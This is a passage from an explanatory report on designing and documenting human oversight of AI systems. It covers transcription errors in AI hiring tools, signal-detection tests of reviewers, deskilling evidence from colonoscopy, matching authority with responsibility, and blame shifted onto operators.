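The manager's main aid is a tool that monitors transcription errors and audio quality. The standard measure of transcription errors is the *word error rate*:

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number the person spoke. Calculating the rate requires a correct transcript, which an employer does not normally have for a new applicant. The tool therefore has to estimate the rate, perhaps from the transcription software's confidence score for each word. The form has no entry for how that estimate could fail.

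The error rate also gives every error the same weight. Suppose an applicant says "I did not miss one deadline". If the software drops "not", the sentence means the opposite, but the error rate is one in six, the same as if the software had harmlessly replaced "one" with "a".

One assumption behind the form is that poor transcription can lower an applicant's score. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested how much such errors produce unfair differences between groups. They transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 interviewees, using one human and four automatic methods, then trained and tested scoring models on the different transcripts. Commercial transcription services were significantly biased in nearly all comparisons by first language, race and gender, but this did not lead to meaningful bias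 in the interview scores.

Mock interviews differ from real ones, and a finding about groups does not rule out that a bad transcript distorts some individuals' scores. Still, the result gives an employer reason to doubt that the error rate is a good warning signal. The tool may flag many applicants whose scores are sound, and it will miss bad scores that have nothing to do with transcription, such as those that reflect peculiarities of the evaluation module's training data. An employer can check its own system by scoring the same recordings twice, once from the automatic transcript and once from a human one.

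When the warning is right, the manager is supposed to ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. If the manager does this by watching the recording, they hear the same poor sound. Across two experiments in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, people rated candidates as 0.44 standard deviations less hirable when the picture and sound were bad. In the second experiment, the difference persisted even though the researchers had warned participants about the effect.

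Automatic subtitles could make matters worse. In *Lost in Transcription* (2026), subtitle errors lowered people's ratings of speakers by the same amount whether or not the speaker had a standard American accent. But transcription software makes more errors with non-standard accents, so those speakers would be marked down more often. If an applicant's recording is bad, a phone call or a second recording would probably be fairer than having a manager watch the first one carefully.

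### A stricter set of entries

The right-hand column below shows how an employer could close these gaps. Its wording and numbers are illustrative and do not come from Gaube and colleagues.

| Field | Published entry | Stricter entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of the hiring manager as overseer | None | May set aside any score without approval. May not stop the module, but can ask the technician to stop it. |
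| Authority of the technician | None | May stop the module for all applicants, at once and without approval. May not restart it. |
| Authority of the compliance officer | None | May stop the module. Alone decides when it restarts, and gives reasons in writing. |
| Frequency of monitoring | None | Manager: every flagged file, before deciding. Technician: every Monday. Compliance officer: within two working days of a report, plus a monthly sample of rejected applicants. |
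| Decision protocol | Training, duties and own discretion | The manager must disregard the score if the tool flags the audio. The technician must stop the module if the weekly transcript test shows a loss of 5 points or more. Both may act sooner on their own judgement. |
| Intervention for poor audio | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently | Offer a phone call or a new recording before any rejection. |
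| Documentation | Reports to the other overseers | For every override or stop: who acted, when, on what signal and why. |
| After a stop | None | Managers assess waiting applicants without scores. The compliance officer reviews all rejections since the last satisfactory test. |

For the weekly transcript test, the employer has a person transcribe 40 recordings by applicants whose first language is not English. The module scores each recording from the human transcript and again from the automatic one, and the technician calculates how many points, on average, these applicants lose with the automatic transcript.

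A larger sample makes the result more reliable. Suppose the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 12 points across recordings. The average over 40 recordings then has a standard error of 12/√40, or about 1.9 points. If the automatic transcripts did no harm on average, an apparent loss of 5 points or more would occur by chance in about 0.4 percent of weeks, or roughly once in five years. With only 10 recordings, the standard error would be 3.8 points, and the employer could expect about five needless stops a year.

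The test can also miss a real problem. If automatic transcripts lowered these applicants' scores by exactly 5 points on average, the measured loss would reach the threshold in only half of the weeks, so the technician would need two weeks on average to catch it. A small employer might take months to collect 40 suitable recordings, and would have to accept slower detection or more false alarms. The test also cannot find bias in the evaluation module, because the same module scores both transcripts. The monthly sample of rejected applicants is meant to find that bias.

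Fixed thresholds also have drawbacks, since staff may take a loss of 4.9 points as proof that all is well, and no list of triggers can anticipate every fault. Gaube and colleagues therefore allow both interventions that an organisation sets in advance and ones that overseers decide on at the time. The stricter entry keeps that freedom but adds a minimum duty, so the technician may stop the module at a loss of 3 points and must stop it at 5. A technician who ignores a loss of 8 points has then clearly broken a rule, whereas under the published entry they could claim to have used their discretion.

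## How should people's competence be described and checked?

A rule requiring the technician to stop the module at a loss of 5 points protects applicants only if the technician can run the transcript test and interpret the result. The 2026 template has a field for abilities in both layers, but someone could fill it in with just "trained staff". That phrase could mean any of four things, and a person may have some of them without the others.

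*Skill in the task* is the ability to do the work without the AI system. *Knowledge of failure modes* means knowing how this particular system goes wrong and what its errors look like. *Noticing* is the ability to catch those errors with the usual workload and interruptions. *Retention* means keeping all three after months of working with the system. An occupational psychologist in her first week with the scoring software may judge applicants very well but not know that poor audio lowers scores. The table uses invented figures to show how an employer could describe a hiring manager on each point.

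| What the entry covers | Weak entry | Checkable entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in the task | Experienced recruiter | In March, judged 30 recordings without scores and agreed with a panel of three assessors on 26 of them. |
| Knowledge of failure modes | Trained in the use of the system | Named the cause of 8 out of 10 faulty outputs from the current software version. Repeats the test after every update. |
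| Noticing errors at work | Reviews all scores carefully | Over eight weeks of normal work, objected to 32 of 40 planted errors and 10 of 1,000 correct scores. |
| Retention | Continuing professional development | Repeats the unaided test every six months. Below 24 out of 30, judges one file in five without a score until the result recovers. |

Different roles need different mixtures of domain and oversight expertise. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says organisations usually give oversight either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. For one group of overseers in air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues want each person to have both kinds of expertise, as a controller with technical training. The hiring manager is a domain expert and the technician is closer to an oversight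 expert, so one sentence about "trained staff" cannot describe them both.

The template needs a separate entry for whether people notice what they should, because skill and effort do not guarantee it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) reports that before the Second World War, people generally believed that training, professionalism and strength of character could prevent mistakes. Studies of wartime radar operators then showed that even highly motivated people missed signals once they had worked beyond a certain time.

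### Noticing errors as signal detection

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing this ability with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error in the AI system's output. A *hit* is an objection to a wrong output, and a *false alarm* is an objection to a correct one. The hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f are the same as in the earlier error count, except that they now refer to objections, whether or not the person has the authority to correct the output. A test therefore has to record objections separately from corrections.

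The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Correct outputs vary in how suspicious they look, and their values form a bell curve. Wrong outputs form a second bell curve, which lies further towards the suspicious end if the reviewer has any skill. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

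d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A reviewer who objects to the same share of correct outputs as wrong ones has a d′ of zero.

The reviewer also has a *decision threshold*, the amount of suspicion it takes to make them object. Raising the threshold lowers hits and false alarms together and leaves d′ unchanged. A common measure of the threshold is c = −[z(h) + z(f)]/2, where a higher value means that the person needs more evidence before objecting. The three invented reviewers from the error count come out as follows:

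| Reviewer | Hits (h) | False alarms (f) | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 80% | 1% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Hesitant | 30% | 0.2% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Erratic | 30% | 2% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The hesitant and erratic reviewers catch equally many errors, so a supervisor who counted only caught errors would rate them equally. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the same theory to language models acting as overseers, points out a similar weakness in using a single accuracy score. The score can rise because the overseer distinguishes good work from bad more clearly or merely because it has become more inclined to flag work as bad.

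Calculating d′ this way assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which may not be true of real data. d′ also has no finite value when someone makes no false alarms. A template entry should therefore give h and f, with the counts used to calculate them, and treat d′ as a summary.

### Low skill and a high threshold

The hesitant reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones fairly well but objects only when almost certain. More lessons on transcription errors would do little to change this. The employer should look at what discourages the reviewer from objecting, such as a form that takes ten minutes or a group leader who complains about delays. Gaube and colleagues note that how bad overseers think errors and interventions would be influences how they interpret what they see.

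Suppose the employer removes those deterrents and the hesitant reviewer starts catching 70 percent of errors. With d′ unchanged, false alarms rise to about 3.4 percent. In 10,000 cases with 200 errors, the reviewer now misses 60 errors instead of 140 but overrides about 330 correct outputs instead of 20. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, total harm falls from 1,420 units to 930. If the two are equally harmful, the total rises from 160 to 390, and the reviewer's original caution was close to ideal. An employer therefore has to decide how much harm each kind of mistake does before telling staff to speak up more.

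The same encouragement would be disastrous with the erratic reviewer. To catch 70 percent of errors with a d′ of 1.5, this reviewer would have to override nearly 16 percent of correct outputs, or about 1,540. Overriding more cautiously would not help much either. If a missed error and a needless override are equally bad, the reviewer would catch only about 7 of the 200 errors at the best threshold, and would make about 5 needless overrides. This reviewer needs to get better at telling errors from correct outputs, or the employer needs to give the job to someone else.

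Low sensitivity can come from the information reviewers are given as well as from their skill. Even a skilled manager who sees only a score of 35 percent can't tell whether the transcript or the answer was bad. An employer can test for this by giving the same manager the recording and transcript alongside the score. If the hit rate rises and false alarms do not, the problem lies more in the screen than in the manager's skill, and the screen needs changing.

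### Testing with planted errors

To measure h and f, an employer can run a *seeded-error test*. The testers mix outputs they know to be wrong with outputs they know to be correct, without telling the reviewer which are which. The reviewer works through them at the normal pace, and the testers count the objections to each kind. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two similar online experiments. Participants checked information that an AI system had extracted, and the researchers used signal detection theory to study how the presentation of the information affected their performance.

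The test needs more material than one might expect. If a manager catches 32 of 40 planted errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 90 percent. False alarms are rarer, so measuring them takes many more files. Among 1,000 correct outputs, the hesitant reviewer would object to about 2, the thorough one to about 10 and the erratic one to about 20. Among only 100, all three might object to none or one.

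Testers also have to know that the "correct" outputs are correct. Suppose they plant errors in live work and assume that every other output is right, when the system gets 2 percent of them wrong. In every 10,000 of those outputs, the thorough reviewer would object to 160 genuine errors and 98 correct outputs, and the testers would record all 258 objections as false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would look like 2.6 percent, and the reviewer would be marked down for catching real errors. A second assessor should check every objection before anyone counts it.

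The hardest problem is that real errors are rare. At an error rate of 2 percent, a manager has to review 2,000 files to find 40 errors, and at 0.5 percent, 8,000. Testers shorten the exercise by planting extra errors. But people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, as the NTSB's investigators pointed out after the Tempe crash. A test in which every third output is wrong therefore probably overstates the share of errors people catch in real work.

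A slower test comes closer to ordinary work. If a manager handles 200 files a day, the employer can add one planted error a day and collect 40 in eight weeks. This raises a 2 percent error rate only to about 2.5 percent, but it would double a 0.5 percent rate. The planted files should belong to fictitious applicants, so nobody loses a real interview because of the test.

Even a realistic test covers only the errors its designers thought of. It may include bad audio but miss a quirk introduced by last month's software update. Testing whether people can detect unfairness is also difficult because, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker observe, the tester must first choose a standard for what counts as unfair.

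All of this takes far more work than ticking a box marked "trained". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a dilemma between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take considerable resources in every setting. An employer can reasonably reserve tests with planted errors for roles where the safety claim depends on how many errors people catch. For example, a claim that managers catch bad transcripts has to be backed by a measurement of how many they catch.

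### Do expertise and training prevent over-reliance?

It would take less work to infer from a person's experience or certificates whether they will notice an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes several experiments that test this inference. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

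| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced readers were then wrong more than half the time. The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was correct, so an employer who tests staff only while the system is working properly could easily conclude that a beginner and a veteran are equally safe.

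These effects may be larger or smaller in a real clinic, because the AI was simulated, the readings had no consequences for patients, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use.

Readers can also be misled when a system fails to mark something. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share they found) fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result is a reason to test people on cases where the AI omits a warning as well as cases where it gives a wrong score.

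The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some could consult ordinary suggestions from a language model, while others could consult suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The physicians given the faulty suggestions reasoned less accurately, so the course did not fully protect them from faulty advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

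General lessons about AI may also miss part of the reason people follow wrong advice. In another experiment in the review, physicians given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, draw on psychological research to argue that excessive trust in automated advice has motivational and organisational causes as well as technical ones, and that the organisation using the system controls many of them. A course certificate is therefore weak evidence that someone will notice errors, and a test with planted errors is good evidence only for the workload under which the employer ran it.

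### Does skill last?

Someone who passes every test in January may do worse by December because the AI system now does the tasks that kept them in practice. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using AI may erode the expertise people need to oversee it.

The most prominent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done *without* the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. In 1,443 such procedures, the share in which the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of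 finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The researchers used existing records and did not assign anyone to work with or without AI. As Sánchez points out, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been changing for unrelated reasons such as the season. The study also cannot show that any loss is permanent.

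A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

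| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they had the AI was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). This range overlaps with the Polish one, so the two results do not clearly contradict each other. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase, and two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

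Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures during the weeks when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If that is right, the loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. But doctors whose system failed suddenly would be in the same position as those in Poland, because they would have been using AI until then.

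Two other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite work by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection was maintained for three years after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. Overall, the evidence justifies checking whether people have lost skill, but not assuming that they have.

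However, detecting a decline in one person's routine results takes a long time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting one doctor's fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures by that doctor before it introduced the AI and as many after. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each over both periods. A hospital can pool its doctors' results, but may then miss individuals who are getting worse. It would get a usable result much sooner if each doctor repeated a fixed set of recorded cases with known answers, without AI. The hiring manager's six-monthly test works in the same way.

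### The competence shadow

People may not use even the skills they retain if they see the AI's answer first. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) develops a theory of this effect for safety engineers who use AI to list the hazards of a product such as a care robot. The "shadow" is how the AI's existing text narrows an engineer's thinking. The paper divides the engineers' competence into domain knowledge, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of the context, and judgement.

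The theory has four causes. The AI's list frames what counts as a hazard, and checking that list takes up time that the engineer could spend looking for what is missing. Engineers then doubt any finding of their own that the AI did not make, and managers shorten the schedule because the first draft took only minutes. For one engineer who reviews an AI draft, Siddique calculates the share of hazards found as:

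Q = a + (1 − a) × s × t × q

Here a is the share of hazards the AI finds, and q is the share the engineer would find alone. The factor s is the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains after the first three effects, and t is the fraction that remains after the time cut. Siddique sets s at 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.168, and t at 0.6. With a at 65 percent and q at 85 percent, the result is 68 percent, so the engineer would have found more hazards without the AI.

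Siddique says that these values are illustrative and that nobody has a standard method for measuring the effects in safety work. He cites experiments on related behaviour, including one in which AI reduced consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. But in his model he assumes that the four effects multiply together and that engineers keep every genuine hazard the AI finds.

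The paper states that the AI would have to find at least 74 percent of hazards for the review to match the engineer working alone, but its own formula gives about 84 percent. It also compares the 68 percent with 88 percent for people and AI who work separately and then combine their results, but the 88 percent figure includes three human analysts. With three people reviewing the AI's draft, the same formula gives about 73 percent.

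The theory still suggests that it would be useful for a competence entry to include the order in which people see information. The manager in the table proved their skill in a test that used recordings without scores. If the score appears before the recording starts at work, that test may overstate what they contribute there. An employer could have managers record a provisional judgement before seeing the score, or run the unaided test and the planted-error test on the same people and compare the results.

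### When the operators cannot be specialists

In the examples so far, an employer who finds a gap in competence can train someone or hire someone better, but hiring is not an option in the template's example on automated insulin delivery. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and these systems use a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm to adjust the background dose, often while the user sleeps. Someone still has to estimate the carbohydrates in each meal and start the mealtime dose. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or seizures, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

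Gaube and colleagues note that when the patient is a child, the main operators may be carers without formal medical education. "Clinical expertise in diabetes" would be a useless entry for this role, because no clinic can put a diabetes nurse in every family's home overnight.

The published entry for real-time overseers is better. It requires them to read glucose trends and compare the device's data with physical symptoms such as shakiness or sweating. But the father of a sleeping three-year-old can't feel those symptoms as an adult patient could. The sensor can also show a false low when the child lies on it, a failure mode listed in the form, so the father has to decide at night whether the alarm is real.

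A checkable entry would describe what a carer must be able to do. For example, before being left alone with the child, each carer could show on a practice device that they can confirm a doubtful reading with a finger-prick test, treat low glucose, suspend the automatic dosing and reach the clinic's night line. The clinic can't plant a wrong dose in a real child's pump, so it would have to use simulated readings, including some false lows. Carers could repeat the exercise after a device update or a long period without problems. The requirement has to hold for the least prepared person who may be in charge, perhaps a grandmother or a babysitter.

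Carers should check readily, because a missed low is far worse than a needless finger-prick. But the form also lists alarm fatigue as a risk, and a family woken by false alarms night after night may start to ignore them. Telling the parents to be more vigilant would be a poor remedy, because they have no colleague to take the next shift. If carers cannot meet the entry after reasonable training, the clinic and the manufacturer have to reduce what the role demands, through better sensors, more cautious settings or a second adult who receives the alarms. If that is not possible, the clinic should not prescribe the system for that child.

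## How should authority and responsibility be matched?

Suppose the father of the sleeping three-year-old passes every exercise on the practice device, but the real pump requires a clinic password to suspend automatic dosing. He has the duty to prevent a dangerous low and the skill to recognise one, but not the authority to stop the dosing. A template lists authority and responsibility separately so that a reader can compare them and find such gaps, which an entry such as "the father is in charge of the pump overnight" would hide.

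Someone can also have authority without responsibility. A technician may have the power to stop a hiring system but no duty to watch it, in which case the power will probably go unused.

### Permission and effective power

Formal permission is what the rules allow a person to do, while effective power is what that person can do in day-to-day work. A technician who is allowed to stop a module also needs a login that works on a Sunday and a stop command that works. They need to know that something is wrong, have enough time to act, and be confident that nobody will punish them for the lost output.

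*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *pseudo-options* for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a broken stop button or acting in a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. An option that is merely unattractive, such as pressing a button that halts a whole production line, is not a pseudo-option, because it does stop the line.

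Fear of a penalty can still keep people from using an option they really have. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after each override may leave an output alone if they think they could not justify changing it. Safety engineers use the term *just culture* for an organisation where people can report problems without fear of blame. According to research cited in *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, University of York, 2024), Uber's self-driving unit fell far short of a just culture before the Tempe crash. Its staff worked under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising safety concerns.

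An authority entry can cover effective power if it includes facts that someone can check. For the technician, these could be the date of the last practice stop, how long it took, and the name of the manager who has agreed to accept the delay.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions. The table matches each condition to fields in the 2026 template.

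| Condition | Meaning | Template fields | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Authority; types of intervention; system interfaces | Practise the intervention |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Abilities; signals; interpretation | Plant errors and count objections |
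| Self-control | The person can decide on an action and carry it through | None of its own; the nearest are constraints and frequency of monitoring | Observe attention over long, uneventful periods |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due | Intentions | No direct check |

Recording an overseer's intentions on a form doesn't show that the overseer holds them. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That person would write "ensure fair admissions" under intentions, just as a conscientious colleague would. An employer learns more by recording what it rewards overseers for and by looking for patterns in each person's overrides.

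A person's self-control depends heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The template has no prompt for self-control, so an employer should add one that covers shift length, breaks and other tasks.

Competence is not on the list because it works through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to understand the situation, stay attentive and use their power well.

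The first three conditions are also what Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility, which leads to their formula:

Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

If Sterz and colleagues are right, an employer cannot make someone morally responsible for an outcome merely by assigning a duty. The clerk who must reject every applicant below 50 percent has no causal power over those rejections, and so is not morally responsible for them. The law may differ, and Sterz and colleagues warn against using their definition as a legal one. They also leave open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given setting, so two auditors could accept all four conditions and still disagree about whether ninety seconds per file gives a manager enough epistemic access.

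Gaube and colleagues turn part of this account into two preconditions for intervening. *Oversight capability* combines the personal requirements listed earlier, such as permission and skill, with coordination between overseers. *Intervention feasibility* covers how often the action is needed, how much effort and money it takes, how urgent it is, and what harm could follow from doing it wrongly or not at all.

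The distinction is useful because a fully capable overseer may have no feasible action. Suppose the technician may stop the hiring module at any time, but 2,000 graduates apply in March. At five minutes per file, managers would need about 167 hours to assess the applications without the module's scores. If the employer has not set those hours aside, the technician will be very reluctant to stop the module in the month when a fault would affect the most people. The authority entry should therefore state how much extra work using that authority would create and who would do it.

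### Drawing who is responsible for what

A person often lacks power over a risk because someone else created it earlier. The method in *What's my role?* traces such links in a diagram built from statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An *actor* can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An *occurrence* is a decision, an action or an omission, including planned tasks. The diagram also shows *resources*, things that actors produce or use, such as a warning or a database. Lines show who uses what, who is subordinate to whom, and who stands in for whom.

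Each line of responsibility has a label for one of four kinds:

- *Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties of a position. In the Tempe test car, the operator had to watch the road.
- *Causal responsibility* means contributing to an outcome. The driving system's late warning contributed to the crash. An AI system can have only this kind of responsibility when something goes wrong, because the York researchers do not consider it a moral agent or a legal person.
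- *Legal responsibility* means liability to punishment, a court order or a claim for compensation.
- *Moral responsibility* originally meant deserving praise or blame. In a later version of the work, Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, base it on *answerability*: others may fairly ask the actor for a justification, and the actor may have a good one.

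To build a model, a team lists the people, institutions and AI systems involved in using the system, along with their tasks and resources. It then adds the development work those tasks depend on and draws the connections. This gives an *initial model* of what everyone plans to do. The team next goes through the model with *guidewords*, prompts that help people think of failures. Chemical engineers have long used prompts such as "too much" to ask what would happen if a worker added too much of a substance. The York guidewords apply to duties, and the examples below use them to examine the hiring system.

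| Guideword | What the team asks | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or never | Does anyone do this? | Nobody re-examines earlier rejections after a fault |
| Misassigned | Is this the right actor? | A compliance officer with no statistics has to judge whether a fall in scores is chance |
| Overloaded | Does the actor have too much to do? | One manager has two hundred files a day |
| Duplicated or conflicting | Do several actors do it, perhaps at cross purposes? | The technician stops the module and a manager restarts it |
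| Insufficient or partial | Does the work fully meet the requirement? | Someone checks audio quality but not the scores |
| Early, late or out of order | Does it happen at the right time? | The fairness report arrives after the job offers |
| Incorrect | Could the actor do it wrongly? | A typist makes errors in the reference transcripts |

The researchers also use the method on a system they are developing, which predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes will soon develop a related condition. The clinician may ignore any prediction, so a simple staff list might make the clinician responsible for every bad one. But the training records have more gaps for deprived patients, which could make predictions for these patients worse, and a clinician can hardly detect this during a consultation. The diagram shows that the gaps come from a database that many clinics filled in over many years.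 The team can then add tasks for people who can reduce the problem.

Project managers often use a simpler chart that lists, for each task, who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Ryan and colleagues consider this too coarse for a long chain of suppliers or for questions of liability. Their own method has had only limited testing, since both worked examples come from its inventors. They acknowledge that knowing how the crash happened shaped their Tempe model. A team with no accident to explain would have to work out for itself which failures to consider.

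### A check for each duty

The York method calls for clinicians, engineers, lawyers and other specialists, whom a small employer may not have. A shorter check, based on the method's guidewords, asks whether each duty on the form has a named role with the competence, authority and time to perform it. If no role is named, the duty is missing. If the role lacks competence or authority, the duty is misassigned, and if it lacks time, the role is overloaded.

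Suppose a mail-order pharmacy uses an AI system to write the dosage instructions on its labels. One pharmacist reviews the labels, and her job description makes her responsible for preventing any wrong label from reaching a patient. She can correct any label on her screen, but each one prints after a fixed delay whether or not she has looked at it. Only the supplier can halt the system. The system produces 75 labels an hour, and she needs a minute to check each one carefully.

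| Duty | Named role | Competence | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct wrong labels | Pharmacist | Yes: caught 80% of planted errors | Yes: may edit any label | No: can check 60 of 75 an hour |
| Halt the system when errors multiply | Pharmacist, by implication | Yes | No | Not relevant without authority |
| Contact patients who received wrong labels | None | – | – | – |

One morning, a software update makes the system write "milligrams" instead of "micrograms" on one label in ten. The pharmacist notices almost at once and phones the supplier, which halts the system four hours later. By then it has produced 300 labels, 30 of them wrong. She has had time to check 240, including about 24 of the wrong ones, and at her usual detection rate has caught about 19. Roughly 11 patients receive dangerous instructions. Even if she had caught every error on the labels she checked, about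 6 wrong labels would have gone out unchecked.

More training would not solve this. The owner could give the pharmacist a stop button, arrange for staff to write labels by hand after a stop, and slow the system to 60 labels an hour. Or the owner could limit the pharmacist's duty to the labels she checks and make a shift manager, who can halt the system, responsible for the rest. Either way, someone still has to take responsibility for contacting patients.

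The check is useful only if its answers are accurate. An owner could write "yes" under authority only because the contract allows the pharmacist to request a halt, so that answer should be based on a practice run.

### Who takes the blame

If a patient died, the pharmacist's job description would make her the obvious person to blame. M. C. Elish described this pattern in the 2019 paper *Moral crumple zones*. A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The York researchers use a similar term, *liability sink*, for an operator who takes the blame for outputs that they did not create and may not understand well enough to correct.

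Ryan and colleagues apply the idea to the Uber crash in Tempe. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues also count Uber's safety failings among the causes of the crash, but no court tested the company's liability for them.

The operator was partly responsible, because she could have watched the road. The objection is that she received too much of the blame, since Uber's decisions about braking, staffing and supervision had made the outcome more dependent on her attention.

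In *Taming Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gudela Grote, Sharon Parker and Kevin Crowston proposed a theory of *control-accountability alignment* among the developers and users of AI. Under this theory, people should have control over the outcomes for which others hold them accountable. Alignment is difficult with AI because the developer shapes how the system behaves and the user decides what to do with each output, so neither controls the whole result.

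At the pharmacy, the supplier controls when the system is updated or halted, while the pharmacist is accountable for the labels. To align control with accountability, the owner can either give the pharmacist control through a stop button or make the supplier accountable through a contract that requires it to pay for any harm from labels printed more than ten minutes after her call.

If a completed form shows that the pharmacist could not halt the system, her employer will find it harder to blame her after an accident. But a careless entry such as "full authority to override" could later be used as evidence against her, even if she had only 48 seconds for each label.

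### The case against wide discretion

Giving overseers more power can do harm, because the power to correct a wrong output is usually also the power to spoil a correct one. Sterz and colleagues note that people who distrust a system, or who are too confident in themselves, sometimes override outputs that were accurate or fair. People in badly designed jobs may override outputs to feel needed.

Experiments give this worry some support. In a 2019 online study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants who used a computed risk score to make predictions about criminal defendants were less accurate than the score alone. They also used the score in a way that raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. The participants were not judges, but their lower accuracy fits the pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues, in which adding a person to an AI system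 tended to improve performance only when the person alone was better at the task than the AI.

These findings suggest that an employer should decide how much discretion to give people by measuring how they use it, but they do not justify removing authority altogether. If a reviewer overrides more correct outputs than the limit calculated earlier for the error count, their discretion is adding errors.

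The authority to override a score can also depend on the direction of the override. A hiring manager could be free to invite an applicant with a low score but need a colleague's agreement to reject one with a high score. This would make it harder for a manager to use overrides to exclude people of colour, while an applicant with poor audio would still get a second chance. However, a prejudiced manager could still exclude people by accepting unfairly low scores.

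Requiring reasons for every override could produce the reluctance that Sterz and colleagues describe. An employer can reduce this effect by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances. Staff should face fewer restrictions on stopping a system than on changing its outputs if the stop is easy to reverse and they can continue the work safely.

### How often people approve what AI agents ask to do

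Software developers now use this kind of authority many times a day. An AI coding agent may ask the developer's permission before it runs a command or deletes a file. If the developer refuses, the agent does not take the action, so refusing is not a pseudo-option.

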